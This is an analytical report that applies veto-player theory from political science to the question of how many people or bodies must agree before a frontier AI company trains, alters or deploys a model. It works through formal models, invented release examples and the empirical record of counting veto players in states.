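# Counting veto players as a measure of the checks on who directs frontier AI

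## What a veto player is, and why count them in an AI company

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Political scientists count veto players to compare how hard it is for governments to change policy. A new law in the United States ordinarily needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the President, while in Britain a single governing party can usually pass one alone. Researchers can try the same count on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, by asking how many separate people or bodies must agree before a company trains, changes or deploys a model.

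The concept comes from comparative politics, where Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, gave the standard definition of a veto player: "an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required for a policy decision". A veto player can protect the status quo, meaning whatever continues if the players do not agree on a change. A collective actor counts as one veto player, however many members it has. On a board of nine that decides by majority, five votes carry a proposal and no single director can stop it, so only the board as a whole is a veto player.

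Some veto players get their power from a constitution, as the two chambers of the US Congress do. Others get it from a political bargain, such as a party in a coalition government that can refuse its partners' bills because the government may fall without it. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls the first kind institutional and the second partisan. The 1995 article also mentions a chair of the US Senate's armed services committee who blocked nominations and policies of two presidents. Tsebelis left such people out when comparing many countries, on the assumption that these exceptions cancel out over enough issues and years, but added that anyone doing a case study has to identify all the relevant veto players. Studying an AI company is a case study, so an investor or a chip supplier without whom nothing can go ahead may belong in the count even if no charter mentions them.

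The definition of a veto player doesn't require the actor to be public-spirited. Ganghof's (2003) critical review, *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, found that all veto player approaches share the basic idea that an actor with a veto uses it to further her own interests. An investor's veto over a release protects the investor, and it protects the public only where their interests coincide.

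### Blocking, delaying, advising, protesting

The count leaves out the many people who can hinder a decision but not stop it. Britain and Austria each have two chambers, but Tsebelis counted only one in each country because the lower chamber can ultimately overrule the upper. He also left out the President of France, whom most people would call powerful, because the office carries no veto over legislation. He expected readers to object that this misclassifies countries. He conceded the point, but answered that powers to appoint governments or declare emergencies were irrelevant to what he was measuring.

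Applied to a company, the rule excludes many people who can influence a decision but can't block it. If the head of a safety team writes a memo against releasing a model, that is advice, and the chief executive can release the model anyway. A contract that gives an outside laboratory thirty days to test the model before launch creates a delay, and engineers who sign an open letter are protesting. Any of these might change the outcome. The chief executive might find the memo persuasive, or thirty days might be too long to wait while a rival is about to launch. The chief executive can go ahead without the engineers unless so many resign that nobody left can run the system, at which point their protest is close to a veto.

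Titles are a poor guide here. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, recommended that AI companies set up an "Internal Deployment Overseeing Board" to supervise how they use their own systems. Whether such a board would be a veto player turns on whether the company could lawfully proceed after the board had refused. (Whether a refusal on paper would hold in practice is a further matter, with tests of its own.)

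Even a solid veto does not let its holder direct a company's AI. The Roman historian Livy described the tribunes of the plebs as having only the right to protest by their veto, while the other party held executive power. Tsebelis cites this passage as the oldest statement he had found of the difference between blocking a decision and choosing what comes up for decision. A foundation that can refuse every release still cannot make the company build a different model. So a count of veto players measures the checks on whoever directs a model but does not identify who that is.

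### Training, altering and deploying a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program and reason across many subjects. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", so California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI, sets a threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

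Developers create a model by training it. They feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called weights, whenever it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, called post-training, developers refine the model by showing it selected examples, or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the rest.

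Altering a model means changing one that already exists. People can do this with the same post-training methods, or without changing the weights, such as by removing a filter that blocks harmful requests or connecting the model to new tools. An analysis for the California State Assembly of SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "post-training modification" as a change to a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning. For counting vetoes, the definition should also cover changes that don't affect capabilities, because retraining a model to favour one political party, or to obey one executive over everyone else, may leave its abilities unchanged.

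Deploying a model means making it available for real use. A company can deploy a model to the public through a website, through other companies' software, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Publishing the weights is the least reversible decision because nobody can recall them. Companies also deploy models internally, often before releasing them to the public, by having staff use them for their own work.

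These are separate decisions because they can need different people's consent. Tsebelis described the same situation in Germany, where some laws needed the agreement of both chambers and others only one, so the number of institutional veto players was one or two depending on the issue. In an AI company, money is the clearest reason for the difference. A training run on the largest scale needs somebody to pay for it and somebody to supply the chips, and either may be able to refuse. Altering a model can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model. A change of that size may need nobody's agreement beyond the small team with access to the weights, and a check that works through the budget would miss it.

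Use inside the company is the easiest part to overlook. Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, argued that the most advanced systems will exist first within the companies that develop them, and that a growing number may never leave. The second claim is a forecast, but there is now some direct evidence for the first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as use only by the developer. Charnock and colleagues also include models that outsiders can buy access to, as long as the model does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research, writing training data or evaluating other models. Their definition suits a count of vetoes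 better, because once a model is helping to build its successor, it matters who had to approve that work, whether or not the public has the model too.

SB 53 already separates some of these occasions. Large developers must publish a framework that covers the risk assessments they make when they decide to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally (Mayer Brown, 2025). A further report is due by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model (DLA Piper, 2025). These duties to publish do not require a developer to obtain anyone's consent.

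Tsebelis remarked that "default solution" would be a more exact term than "status quo", since things do not always stay as they were when there is no agreement. Before a training run starts, the default is no run. Once a model is in service, the default is that it stays in service, and a body whose consent was necessary for the launch may have no power to order a withdrawal. The same veto can therefore block a dangerous model before launch or prevent its removal from the market afterward.

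### Boards, shares and parents

Delaware has long been the preferred state for American companies to incorporate in, and its law is the usual starting point for working out who decides what. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. According to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, business decisions generally belong to the board, though some major transactions also need shareholders' consent. In practice, boards leave daily business to a chief executive whom they hire and can dismiss. If no charter, contract or policy adds to these rules, a chief executive may be able to order a training run or a release without asking anybody, and the number of veto players for that decision is one.

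Shareholders matter mainly because they elect the board. A company can issue some shares with one vote each and others with ten. Suppose the public holds 90 million one-vote shares and the founder holds 10 million ten-vote shares. The founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 100 million of its 190 million votes, nearly 53%. That majority ordinarily lets the founder choose the directors, so requiring the board's consent is a weaker check on the founder than it appears. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025) puts Mark Zuckerberg's voting power at Meta even higher, above 60%.

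Shareholders other than founders can also get around a board. The Delaware Code also lets a company make contracts with its shareholders despite the rule that the board manages its affairs. Renta, writing for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, argues that a 2024 change in Delaware law lets large early investors second-guess boards and effectively control them. That is a critic's reading, but it suggests that investors could become extra veto players.

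Two other legal forms often appear among AI developers. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. This duty does not by itself add anyone who must agree to a decision, so the number of veto players stays the same. A nonprofit parent is a charity or foundation that controls the company, for instance by holding most of the votes or appointing the directors. It can add a veto player, but if it appoints and dismisses the company's board at will, the parent and the board may amount to a single veto player.

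### Why market share does not answer the question

People who worry about concentrated power in AI usually start with the number of companies and their market shares. A hypothetical example shows what these measures leave out.

In one country, five AI companies each have 20% of sales, and each is run by a founder who is chief executive and holds most of the votes. In a second country, one company has 80% of sales and two small rivals have 10% each. To train, alter or deploy a frontier model, even for its own use, the big company needs the consent of its board, a foundation whose trustees it can neither appoint nor remove, and a public licensing agency. Nobody can dismiss or overrule all three.

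Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. The first country, with five companies at 20% each, scores 2,000. The second, with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, scores 6,600, so by this measure it is more than three times as concentrated. Suppose a chief executive wants to retrain the company's best model so that it quietly serves his own interests, and then put it to work inside the company. In the first country, each chief executive is the only veto player in his company, so any of the five can simply give the order and the other four can't block it. In the second country, the chief executive of the dominant company needs three separate agreements.

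Rivals do exert some pressure, since customers can leave a company that releases a bad product, and the fear of losing them may restrain a founder. But this pressure can only discourage a decision, not block it, and it has little effect on decisions about a model that has no customers because only the company's staff use it. Market share also measures how far a decision reaches, which the veto count does not. If the three bodies in the second country did agree on something foolish, their decision would affect four-fifths of the market. Renta likewise distinguishes the monopoly power of large technology companies from the concentration of that power in a few individuals.

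Counting veto players in an AI company means asking how many people or bodies, none of whom controls another, must agree to a given decision to train, alter or deploy a given frontier model. Nobody appears to have published a settled answer for AI developers. The evidence is scattered and varies greatly in quality, so this report discusses each kind separately. It starts with the formal theory and the record of states, where veto players have been counted for decades, then covers methods for counting them in AI companies, company documents and safety policies, laws and supply contracts, and occasions when somebody tried to say no.

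## What the formal theory predicts

Tsebelis's theory treats every policy as a point in space. He introduces it with a legislature that has to set a defence budget and a social security budget. Defence spending runs along one axis of a graph and social security spending along the other, so any pair of budgets is a point on the graph. Each legislator has an ideal point, the pair he likes best, and prefers points nearer to it. The status quo, the policy now in force, is also a point on the graph.

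A legislator would vote only for policies that are closer to his ideal point than the status quo is. These policies lie inside a circle centered on his ideal point that passes through the status quo. If two people must both agree, only policies in the area where their circles overlap can replace the status quo. This area is the winset, the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Tsebelis uses its size to measure how open a system is to change. When the winset is small, any change must be small, and the players may decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

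When the circles don't overlap, the status quo lies in the unanimity core, the set of points that the veto players cannot all agree to leave. With three players, the core is the triangle that joins their ideal points, because any move from a point inside it takes policy farther from at least one player's ideal. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, likewise defines the core of a constitution as the outcomes that nobody can change given the amendment rules and the actors' preferences. The same charter can therefore be rigid one year and flexible the next if the people working under it change their preferences.

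A large winset allows change but doesn't cause it. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a book chapter that applies the theory to constitutional amendments, therefore predicts that rigid constitutions will all change rarely, while flexible ones will differ widely in how often they change, since some countries will use the freedom and others won't. By the same reasoning, an AI company with one veto player need not be reckless. Its policy follows that person's wishes, and when someone else takes over, it moves to the successor's ideal point.

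### Number, distance and cohesion

The size of the winset depends on how many veto players there are, how far apart their preferences are, and how united each is internally.

Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset. Any outcome that four players all prefer to the status quo is also one that three of them prefer, so the four-player winset must lie inside the three-player one, though it may be just as large. An extra veto player makes change harder or makes no difference, and we can't tell which from the number of veto players alone.

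The overlap between two players' circles also shrinks or stays the same if one player moves directly away from the other along a straight line. The distance between players depends on the subject. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives the example of social democrats and Christian democrats in one government, who may agree about pensions but not about religion in schools. A company's board and its safety committee might similarly agree about a coding assistant but be far apart on publishing a model's weights, even though both decisions have the same number of veto players.

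To model cohesion, suppose a board decides by simple majority and its directors' preferred positions are scattered across the page. Many different majorities can form, and each would accept somewhat different changes. Tsebelis handles this with the yolk, a device from the mathematics of voting. Draw every line that has a majority of directors on each side, counting any directors on the line as being on both sides. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all these lines. If its radius is r and its centre is a distance d from the status quo, every change the board could accept lies within d + 2r of that centre. A single person at the centre would accept only changes within d of it, so a divided board may let through changes that this person would refuse.

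The yolk is usually small and tends to shrink as the number of voters grows, so it probably matters more for a board of nine than for a parliament of several hundred. Even in large chambers it can leave some room for change. In a rough sketch of American politics, Tsebelis places the status quo inside the triangle formed by the House, the Senate and the President. If each of the three were a single person, no change would be possible. But the two chambers contain shifting majorities, so small changes can still pass. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed while more modest changes could follow.

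The effect of internal division reverses when a body needs more than a simple majority. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* places seven legislators at positions 1 to 7 on a line. If a change needs five votes, they cannot move any policy between 3 and 5, and if it needs six, that range widens to between 2 and 6. Spreading the legislators farther apart would also widen the range, because the last votes would have to come from people with more distant views. Division within a safety committee may therefore make it a looser check when a bare majority can approve a release, but a tighter one when approval takes two-thirds.

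Voting thresholds can greatly affect how easily a decision passes. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, counted how many combinations of the European Union's 25 member states could pass a decision in the Council of Ministers. Under the Treaty of Nice, 3.6% of all possible combinations could do so. Under a draft that required only a majority of countries with 60% of the population, the share was over 22%. He notes that the calculation ignores which countries actually agree with one another. Absences can also raise the threshold in practice without a rule change. If a decision needs a majority of all members, present or not, and a third of them stay away, it needs three-quarters of the votes cast.

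A body that requires unanimity makes each member a veto player. European governments each had a veto until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced majority voting on many subjects. Tsebelis treats this as a change from many veto players to one collective player. He notes that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that the single market was complete within five years.

### When an added veto changes nothing

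An added veto player makes no difference if its ideal point lies among those of the existing players. Tsebelis calls this absorption. For example, if the players' ideal points lie on a line and the two at the ends both accept a change, any player between them will accept it too.

The rule also holds in two or more dimensions, which Tsebelis proves by contradiction. Suppose a newcomer's ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by three existing players' ideal points, and those three all prefer some proposal to the status quo while the newcomer does not. A straight line halfway between the proposal and the status quo, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates the players who prefer the proposal from those who don't. All three corners of the triangle are on the proposal's side, so the whole triangle is too. That includes the newcomer's ideal point, so the newcomer must also prefer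 the proposal, which contradicts the assumption.

In France, for example, a president who belongs to the parliamentary majority adds nothing as a veto player over government ordinances, because he wants roughly what the majority wants. President Mitterrand, a Socialist facing a right-wing majority, refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. His veto mattered because he and the majority wanted different things, but only until the majority turned to ordinary legislation.

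Absorption depends on preferences, not on who appoints whom. (If one company body can dismiss or overrule another, that is a separate reason to count the two as one.) An independent regulator can be redundant today because it agrees with people who already have vetoes. If those people later become willing to accept changes it would reject, its veto starts to bind, so a veto can be worth having even while it has no effect.

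### A release decision on a line

The numbers in the following example are invented. A line measures how far a release departs from an AI developer's present practice, which is set at 0. A release at 2 might add a few tools to an existing product, while a release at 10 might give everyone a much more capable model with few restrictions. Negative numbers mean pulling back from what the company already does.

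Three players must agree. The chief executive's ideal is 10, the board's is 8 and the safety committee's is 3. If the board decides by majority, 8 is the ideal of its median director, whose vote decides the board's choice when positions lie on a line.

A player whose ideal is a positive number x prefers anything between 0 and 2x to staying at 0. The safety committee, whose ideal is 3, prefers 5 to 0 because 5 is closer to 3. It is indifferent between 6 and 0, which are equally far from 3. So the committee accepts releases up to 6, the board up to 16 and the chief executive up to 20. All three accept releases from 0 to 6, and this range is the winset.

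The board does not affect that result, because its ideal lies between the committee's 3 and the chief executive's 10. Its veto is absorbed, meaning that the committee and the chief executive would allow exactly the same releases if the board had no veto. Without the committee, the board would narrow the acceptable range from 20 to 16, but the chief executive could still get the release he wants, at 10.

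Now suppose a law also requires a regulator's consent. The effect depends entirely on the regulator's policy position, as the table shows. The table assumes that the chief executive makes the proposal and that an indifferent player says yes.

| Regulator's ideal | Regulator accepts | All four accept | Chief executive proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | – | 0 to 6 (three players) | 6 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
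| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| −2 | −4 to 0 | no change | nothing |

There are four veto players wherever the regulator stands, but its effect depends on its position. A regulator at 5 is absorbed because it stands between the committee and the chief executive, so it would block nothing that they would both accept. A regulator at 1 cuts the largest possible release by two-thirds. A regulator at −2 wants the company to retreat while the other three want it to advance, so no change is acceptable to all four.

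Real people would be hard to place on such a line because a release differs from present practice in several ways at once. A committee might welcome a new safety filter but object to the autonomy of the model behind it. Players may also accept something they dislike in return for a reward, which Tsebelis leaves out of his analysis. For example, a chief executive could offer the safety committee more staff if it approves a release at 7. The example shows that anyone counting veto players also needs to know other facts, chiefly each player's preferences and what happens if the players fail to agree.

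### Who writes the proposal

The winset gives a range of points, and the agenda setter chooses among them by making the other players a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The agenda setter proposes its own ideal point if that lies in the winset, and otherwise the nearest point that the others will accept.

In the example, the chief executive wants 10 but can't get it, so proposes 6. The safety committee agrees but gains nothing, because 6 is as far from its ideal as present practice, which is at 0. If the committee wrote the proposal, it would propose 3, and the board and the chief executive would both accept because they prefer 3 to 0. With the same three vetoes, the release is therefore at 6 or 3, depending on who writes the proposal.

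Tsebelis states the general rule that drafting power, or agenda setting, matters less when the set of outcomes that can replace the status quo is smaller. With the regulator at 1, the chief executive and the committee would both propose 2, while the regulator would choose 1 if it had the drafting power. With the regulator at −2, it makes no difference who drafts.

A person's title doesn't always show whether they hold this power. Tsebelis argues that Congress sets the agenda for legislation in the United States, because it can rewrite a bill as it likes before presenting it to the President to sign or veto. Hillary Clinton presented a draft health plan on her husband's behalf, but committees in Congress proposed so many contradictory changes that the draft failed. In an AI company, the comparable power probably lies with whoever decides which model is ready, which safeguards go with it and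 which options the board sees. A safety committee that can only accept or refuse the package is in the President's position. It can limit how far the company goes, but in the example it gets 6 when it would have preferred 3.

### Starting and stopping

Vetoes protect whatever continues by default, and the default changes when a company begins a training run or puts a model into service. In the example with three players and no regulator, once they agree on a release at 6, that release becomes the status quo. Suppose an incident then lowers the safety committee's ideal to 0 and the board's to 5, while the chief executive still wants 10. The committee and the board now want to pull back, but if a withdrawal needs everybody's agreement, the chief executive can keep the release in place by refusing. Likewise, if all three must agree to stop a training run, any one of them can keep it going.

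Suppose instead that all three must agree to start, but any one of them can order a stop, which in the example means a return to 0. After the incident, the safety committee would order a withdrawal. The board would not, because 6 is only one step from its new ideal and 0 is five steps away. The most worried player therefore decides whether to stop, and the stop lasts as long as that player stays worried, because restarting requires all three to agree and a committee whose ideal is 0 will accept nothing else.

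These two companies have the same number of veto players over a launch. They differ in how many people must agree to stop: three in one company and a single person, whoever it may be, in the other. Under the second rule nobody has a veto over stopping at all, because no individual's refusal can prevent it. A count for an AI developer therefore needs one number for starting and another for stopping. (For published weights, only the starting number matters.)

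Adding people also has opposite effects under the two rules. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* distinguishes added constraints from added alternatives. Requiring another person's consent can't make a change easier, and adding another route to the same change can't make it harder. If a company gives a fourth person the power to stop a run alone, it adds an alternative, and stopping becomes easier or stays as it was. If it requires a fourth person's signature on every order to stop, it adds a constraint. A chart would show four responsible people in both cases.

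The right to stop can affect what people propose at the start. The safety committee is indifferent between keeping a release at 6 and going back to 0. If its ideal later moved from 3 to 2, it would prefer 0 and order a withdrawal. A chief executive who expected such a shift and wanted the release to last would do better to ask for 4. He might also refuse to invest in a costly training run that any one of three people could end, either out of sincere alarm or to win a concession on something else.

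*Collective Sampling* (2023) models groups that gather information before they act, under a rule that specifies who can end the search. Each extra piece of information helps the group decide. The group learns too little if either of two members can end the search alone, but may learn too much if both must agree, continuing when both would have been better off stopping earlier. The closest parallel in AI is testing before a release. Letting either the chief executive or the safety committee declare the tests finished risks a hasty launch, while requiring both to agree risks testing for too long. The paper doesn't deal with dangerous systems already in service, where stopping late could do far more harm than stopping early.

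A company can also change the default without changing the list of veto players. Tsebelis mentions countries where last year's budget carries over if parliament fails to pass a new one, so everyone knows in advance what will happen if they disagree. A developer could instead make a model's approval expire after six months unless all three players renew it. Until then, a chief executive with a veto over withdrawal can keep the model in service. When the approval expires, the safety committee can end the service by declining to renew it.

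Whether this is an improvement depends on one's view of the system that is running. Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is good, since people will want the status quo to be hard to change only if they like it. Someone who trusts a deployed model, or whose hospital relies on it, has reason to fear a rule that lets one nervous official switch it off.

The safety committee might agree to start a risky training run because the chief executive has promised to halt it if the tests go badly. The reasoning behind the core assumes that such agreements are enforceable, as *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* makes explicit. But once the run is under way, the default favours the chief executive, and if stopping needs his consent, the committee depends on him to keep his promise. The committee would not have to rely on that promise if it could stop the run on its own.

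## What counts of veto players have shown about states

Applying the theory exactly requires knowing every player's ideal point. Nobody knows these points for a hundred governments over several decades, so researchers comparing that many countries had to use substitutes.

### Three ways to get a number

Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, places all possible policies on a line from 0 to 1 and assumes that the status quo and each veto player's preferred policy are equally likely to fall anywhere on it. His index of political constraints is one minus the average share of the line on which every veto player would agree to a change, so a ruler whom nobody can block scores 0.

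Suppose there are two veto players, an executive and a legislature. Their preferred policies and the status quo are three points on a line from 0 to 1, which on average fall at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. They can appear in six orders. In two of these the status quo is in the middle, so the players want to move in opposite directions and nothing can pass, which gives a constraint of 1. In the other four the status quo is at one end. If it is at 1/4, for example, both players prefer anything between 1/4 and 3/4 to the status quo. That range is half the line, so the constraint is 1/2. The average over the six orders is 2/3.

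Henisz's scores for larger numbers of independent veto players rise more and more slowly:

| Independent veto players | Constraint score | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2/3 (0.67) | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4/5 (0.80) | 0.13 |
| 4 | 13/15 (0.87) | 0.07 |
| 5 | 19/21 (0.90) | 0.04 |

From two players upward, the scores fit the formula 1 − 4/((n + 1)(n + 2)), where n is the number of players. For a single player the formula would give 1/3, but Henisz sets the score at 0 because an unchecked executive can always get the policy he wants. That choice accounts for half of the rise from 0 to 2/3 when a second player is added. Each additional player raises the score by less, but this pattern follows from the assumption that preferences are random and independent, not from observations of real governments.

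Henisz then adjusts the scores for party control. If the executive's party holds every seat in the legislature, the two count as one player, and the score rises as the majority becomes less secure. In Guyana in 1990, the president's party held 42 of 53 seats, so the score was 0.24 instead of 0.67. Bolivia had three veto players that year, more than Guyana, and an opposition party controlled both chambers. But the chambers were so fragmented that Henisz expected them to have trouble uniting against the president, so he cut the score from 0.80 to 0.21, below Guyana's.

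Henisz says in his *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (2016) that he set aside agenda setting and the relative authority of different institutions. He had no direct measure of courts' independence over time for the original index, so he relied partly on risk analysts' ratings of law and order, while conceding that repression can also produce order.

The World Bank's Database of Political Institutions, which Beck and colleagues introduced in 2001, has a simpler variable called "checks". According to *Measures of Political Risk* (2016), it is a count of veto players, adjusted for whether they are independent of one another. The adjustment depends on the electoral rules, the players' parties and how competitive elections are. A country without an effective legislature gets the lowest score. Each further veto player adds the same amount, whereas in Henisz's index the fifth adds only about 6% as much as the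 second. The World Bank variable measures preferences only on a three-point scale, which is too coarse to show how far apart two players are.

Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, measured the ideological distance between veto players instead of counting them. His index covers 23 OECD countries in every quarter from 1950 to 2005. He lists the governing parties and any second chamber or president with real influence, and uses party manifestos to place each on a left-right scale. The score is the distance between the two players farthest apart, so players in between don't affect it, as the absorption rule implies. The list changes over time. Sweden's second chamber, for example, drops out after its abolition in 1970. Jahn leaves out courts, divisions within each player and the filibuster, a rule that lets a minority of US senators hold up a bill.

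These indices correlate too weakly to be measuring the same thing. Jahn found that Tsebelis's index, which uses experts' ratings of party positions, correlates at only 0.40 with Henisz's three-player version and 0.19 with his five-player version, where 1 would be perfect agreement. He concluded that Henisz's data can't validly be used to test Tsebelis's theory.

Jahn's index shows that some of the disagreement comes from how preferences are measured. When he replaced Tsebelis's fixed ratings with manifesto positions that change over time, the new index had a correlation of only 0.58 with the old one. Adding more second chambers and presidents then made far less difference, as that version had a correlation of 0.98 with the one before it.

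### What the tests found

In his best-known test, published in 1999, Tsebelis examined whether governments in European democracies passed fewer significant labour laws when the parties in power were ideologically farther apart. They did, but the effect was small. Ganghof reports that the most diverse government passed on average about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The result was also no longer statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which lasted so long that they had more time to pass laws.

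When the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries came under pressure to cut theirs. Hallerberg and Basinger (1998) compared the cuts that followed and found smaller ones in countries with more than one veto player. Ganghof doubts that vetoes were the reason. Left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich, so he thinks finance ministers everywhere had changed their minds about what high rates would do to their economies. If everyone with a veto had come to want a cut, the number of veto players would not matter. Australia also made its large cut despite having an additional veto player in its Senate.

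Henisz tested whether constraints help economies grow, on the theory that investors will commit money for decades only if they trust the rules to last. He calculated scores for as many as 157 countries from 1960 to 1994 and controlled for starting income, schooling, life expectancy and other influences on growth. A rise of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between El Salvador's score and Taiwan's, was associated with extra growth of 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year, depending on the statistical method. Business analysts' ratings of country risk were more strongly associated with growth, at about 1.3 points, though Henisz notes that such ratings are subjective and probably reflect more than political institutions. He also accepts that vetoes can lock in bad policies, citing German labour-market rules and Brazilian public finances. His result is an average over many decisions,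 most of which could be reversed later, so it provides little evidence about whether a veto would stop a single disastrous decision.

The worry about AI is closer to the fear that a ruler will abuse his power or overthrow a democracy, which none of these tests examines directly. The nearest evidence is that Henisz's scores fell markedly in Chile under Pinochet and in the Philippines under Marcos. But the score depends on whether a country has an effective legislature, and both men closed theirs, so the fall reflects the removal of veto players. It can't show that veto players restrain a ruler who is willing to remove them.

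Tsebelis's theory suggests that vetoes could even make matters worse because, as Ganghof summarises it, a presidential system in which nobody can change policy may itself become unstable. Chile fits this account, since its elected president faced a hostile majority in Congress before the coup of 1973, but the coup had many other causes and a single case is weak evidence.

### Who counts, and for how much

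Ganghof's criticism of this research starts with the problem of identifying veto players. A researcher who is free to choose whom to include can nearly always make a veto explanation fit. He cites a study of pension reform in which the British government, usually the standard example of a single veto player, made concessions. The study explains these concessions by splitting the government into several players.

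Courts are also hard to classify. Tsebelis usually leaves constitutional judges out because politicians with vetoes choose them and will pick people who share their views, so the judges' vetoes are absorbed. Ganghof answers that people can share goals and still disagree about policies. German politicians and judges both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally, but the politicians almost always want exceptions because they also have to think about budgets and elections. The constitutional court doesn't, and it became a crucial veto player on tax. A safety committee whose members all believe in their company's mission might similarly come to disagree with the chief executive if he has to raise money and they don't.

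Whether a body counts as a veto player can also change while its legal powers stay the same. *Institutions and Reform Policy* (Merkel 2003) tracks this in the Bundesrat, Germany's second chamber, where the state governments vote. When a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, state governments on its side held 35 of the 69 votes and the opposition held 16. By April 2002 the opposition held 35 and the coalition's side 16. The other 18 votes were uncertain for most of the period. Only about 55% of laws needed the chamber's consent, and German governments became skilled at splitting bills to pass the parts that did not need it.

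The second problem is that different veto players may not be equivalent. Ganghof discusses a seven-point index that adds up constitutional obstacles, which assumes that the seventh has the same effect as the first. Its creators gave double weight to strong federalism and strong second chambers, which raised the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best supported their argument. Ganghof also notes that minor parties with no chance of governing have usually held the deciding votes in Australia's Senate. They have little to gain from making the government fail, so they tend to amend bills and let them through. A large opposition party with the same formal power would have more reason to block them.

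Ganghof and Bräuninger suggest expressing this difference as a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance a player will accept between the new policy and its ideal, divided by the distance between the status quo and that ideal. An opposition party may have a ratio below 1, meaning that it wants more than a slight improvement on the status quo, because voters tend to credit the government for whatever passes. The invented safety committee in the release example, whose ideal was 3 steps from the status quo, had a ratio of 1 and accepted releases up to 6. With a ratio of 0.6, it would accept only releases within 1.8 steps of its ideal, so its upper limit would fall to 4.8. Committee members who expect to be blamed for a bad release might behave this way.

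Ganghof's third objection, about how researchers identify preferences, is the most damaging for the statistical tests. Most of these tests use a party's general left-right position, which is a poor guide to what it wants on a specific issue such as corporate tax. He suspects that if the labour-law test had failed, readers would have blamed the crude scores and kept the theory. If so, the test's success is only weak evidence for the theory. Case studies have a different problem, because researchers often infer what a player wanted from what it did, then use that supposed preference to explain the same action.

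Jahn's index is a partial answer, since he lets party positions change over time and has also built a version for environmental policy. But he had to estimate positions for the years between elections, because parties write manifestos for elections, and a manifesto may not mention a bill that the government later proposes. Tsebelis warned that counting veto players alone may mislead, which is why the labour-law test measured distance. Ganghof regards the approach as a coherent framework that becomes testable only when a researcher adds specific claims about who wants what.

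### Vetoes that nobody uses

Veto players block much less often than the theory predicts. In *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, König and Junge (2009) studied 48 contested proposals from the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws. Experts had estimated what each of the 15 member governments wanted on every disputed issue and how much it cared. From these estimates, König and Junge predicted 176 votes against the proposals. Only 14 of the 719 votes the governments cast were against, and every proposal passed. Where the rules required unanimity, so that a single No would have defeated the proposal, the model predicted 47 votes against and there were none.

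Some of the gap may come from errors in the experts' estimates, and other scholars attribute it to a norm of consensus among the governments. König and Junge offer two strategic explanations. First, the Commission avoids proposals that are likely to fail. The governments in the sample were far more likely to want further European integration than less of it, which suggests that the Commission chose its subjects carefully. Second, governments trade votes. A government that dislikes a fisheries proposal may accept it in return for support on a proposal it cares about more. In simulations that bundled proposals from the same policy area or period, predicted support rose quickly when only a few were linked. The simulations show that beneficial trades were available, but König and Junge did not observe governments making them.

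Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, found that the EU's Council and Parliament had also very rarely used their power to veto secondary legislation proposed by the Commission. They point out that the power may still have affected the bargaining. A veto holder that never refuses may agree with the proposals, may have traded its consent for something else, or may have got its way before any vote. The same ambiguity will arise with AI companies' safety bodies. Early drafts and private negotiations would be better evidence than final votes.

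### When every member has a veto

Poland went further than almost any other state in giving people vetoes. In the seventeenth century, the liberum veto let a single noble end a session of the Sejm, the Polish parliament, and void everything it had done. Michael Munger describes the rule in a review of Tsebelis's book for the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank. The nobles thought the veto was essential to protecting their liberty. Most people now blame it for making the state too weak to survive, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the country among themselves.

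Under Henisz's formula, a parliament of 100 members with independent preferences, each holding a veto, would score 0.9996, only a little higher than the 0.90 for five veto players. But the share of policies that everyone would accept in place of the status quo is about 9.5% with five veto players and 0.04% with 100. The Polish veto was harsher still, because it also voided bills that the objector did not oppose.

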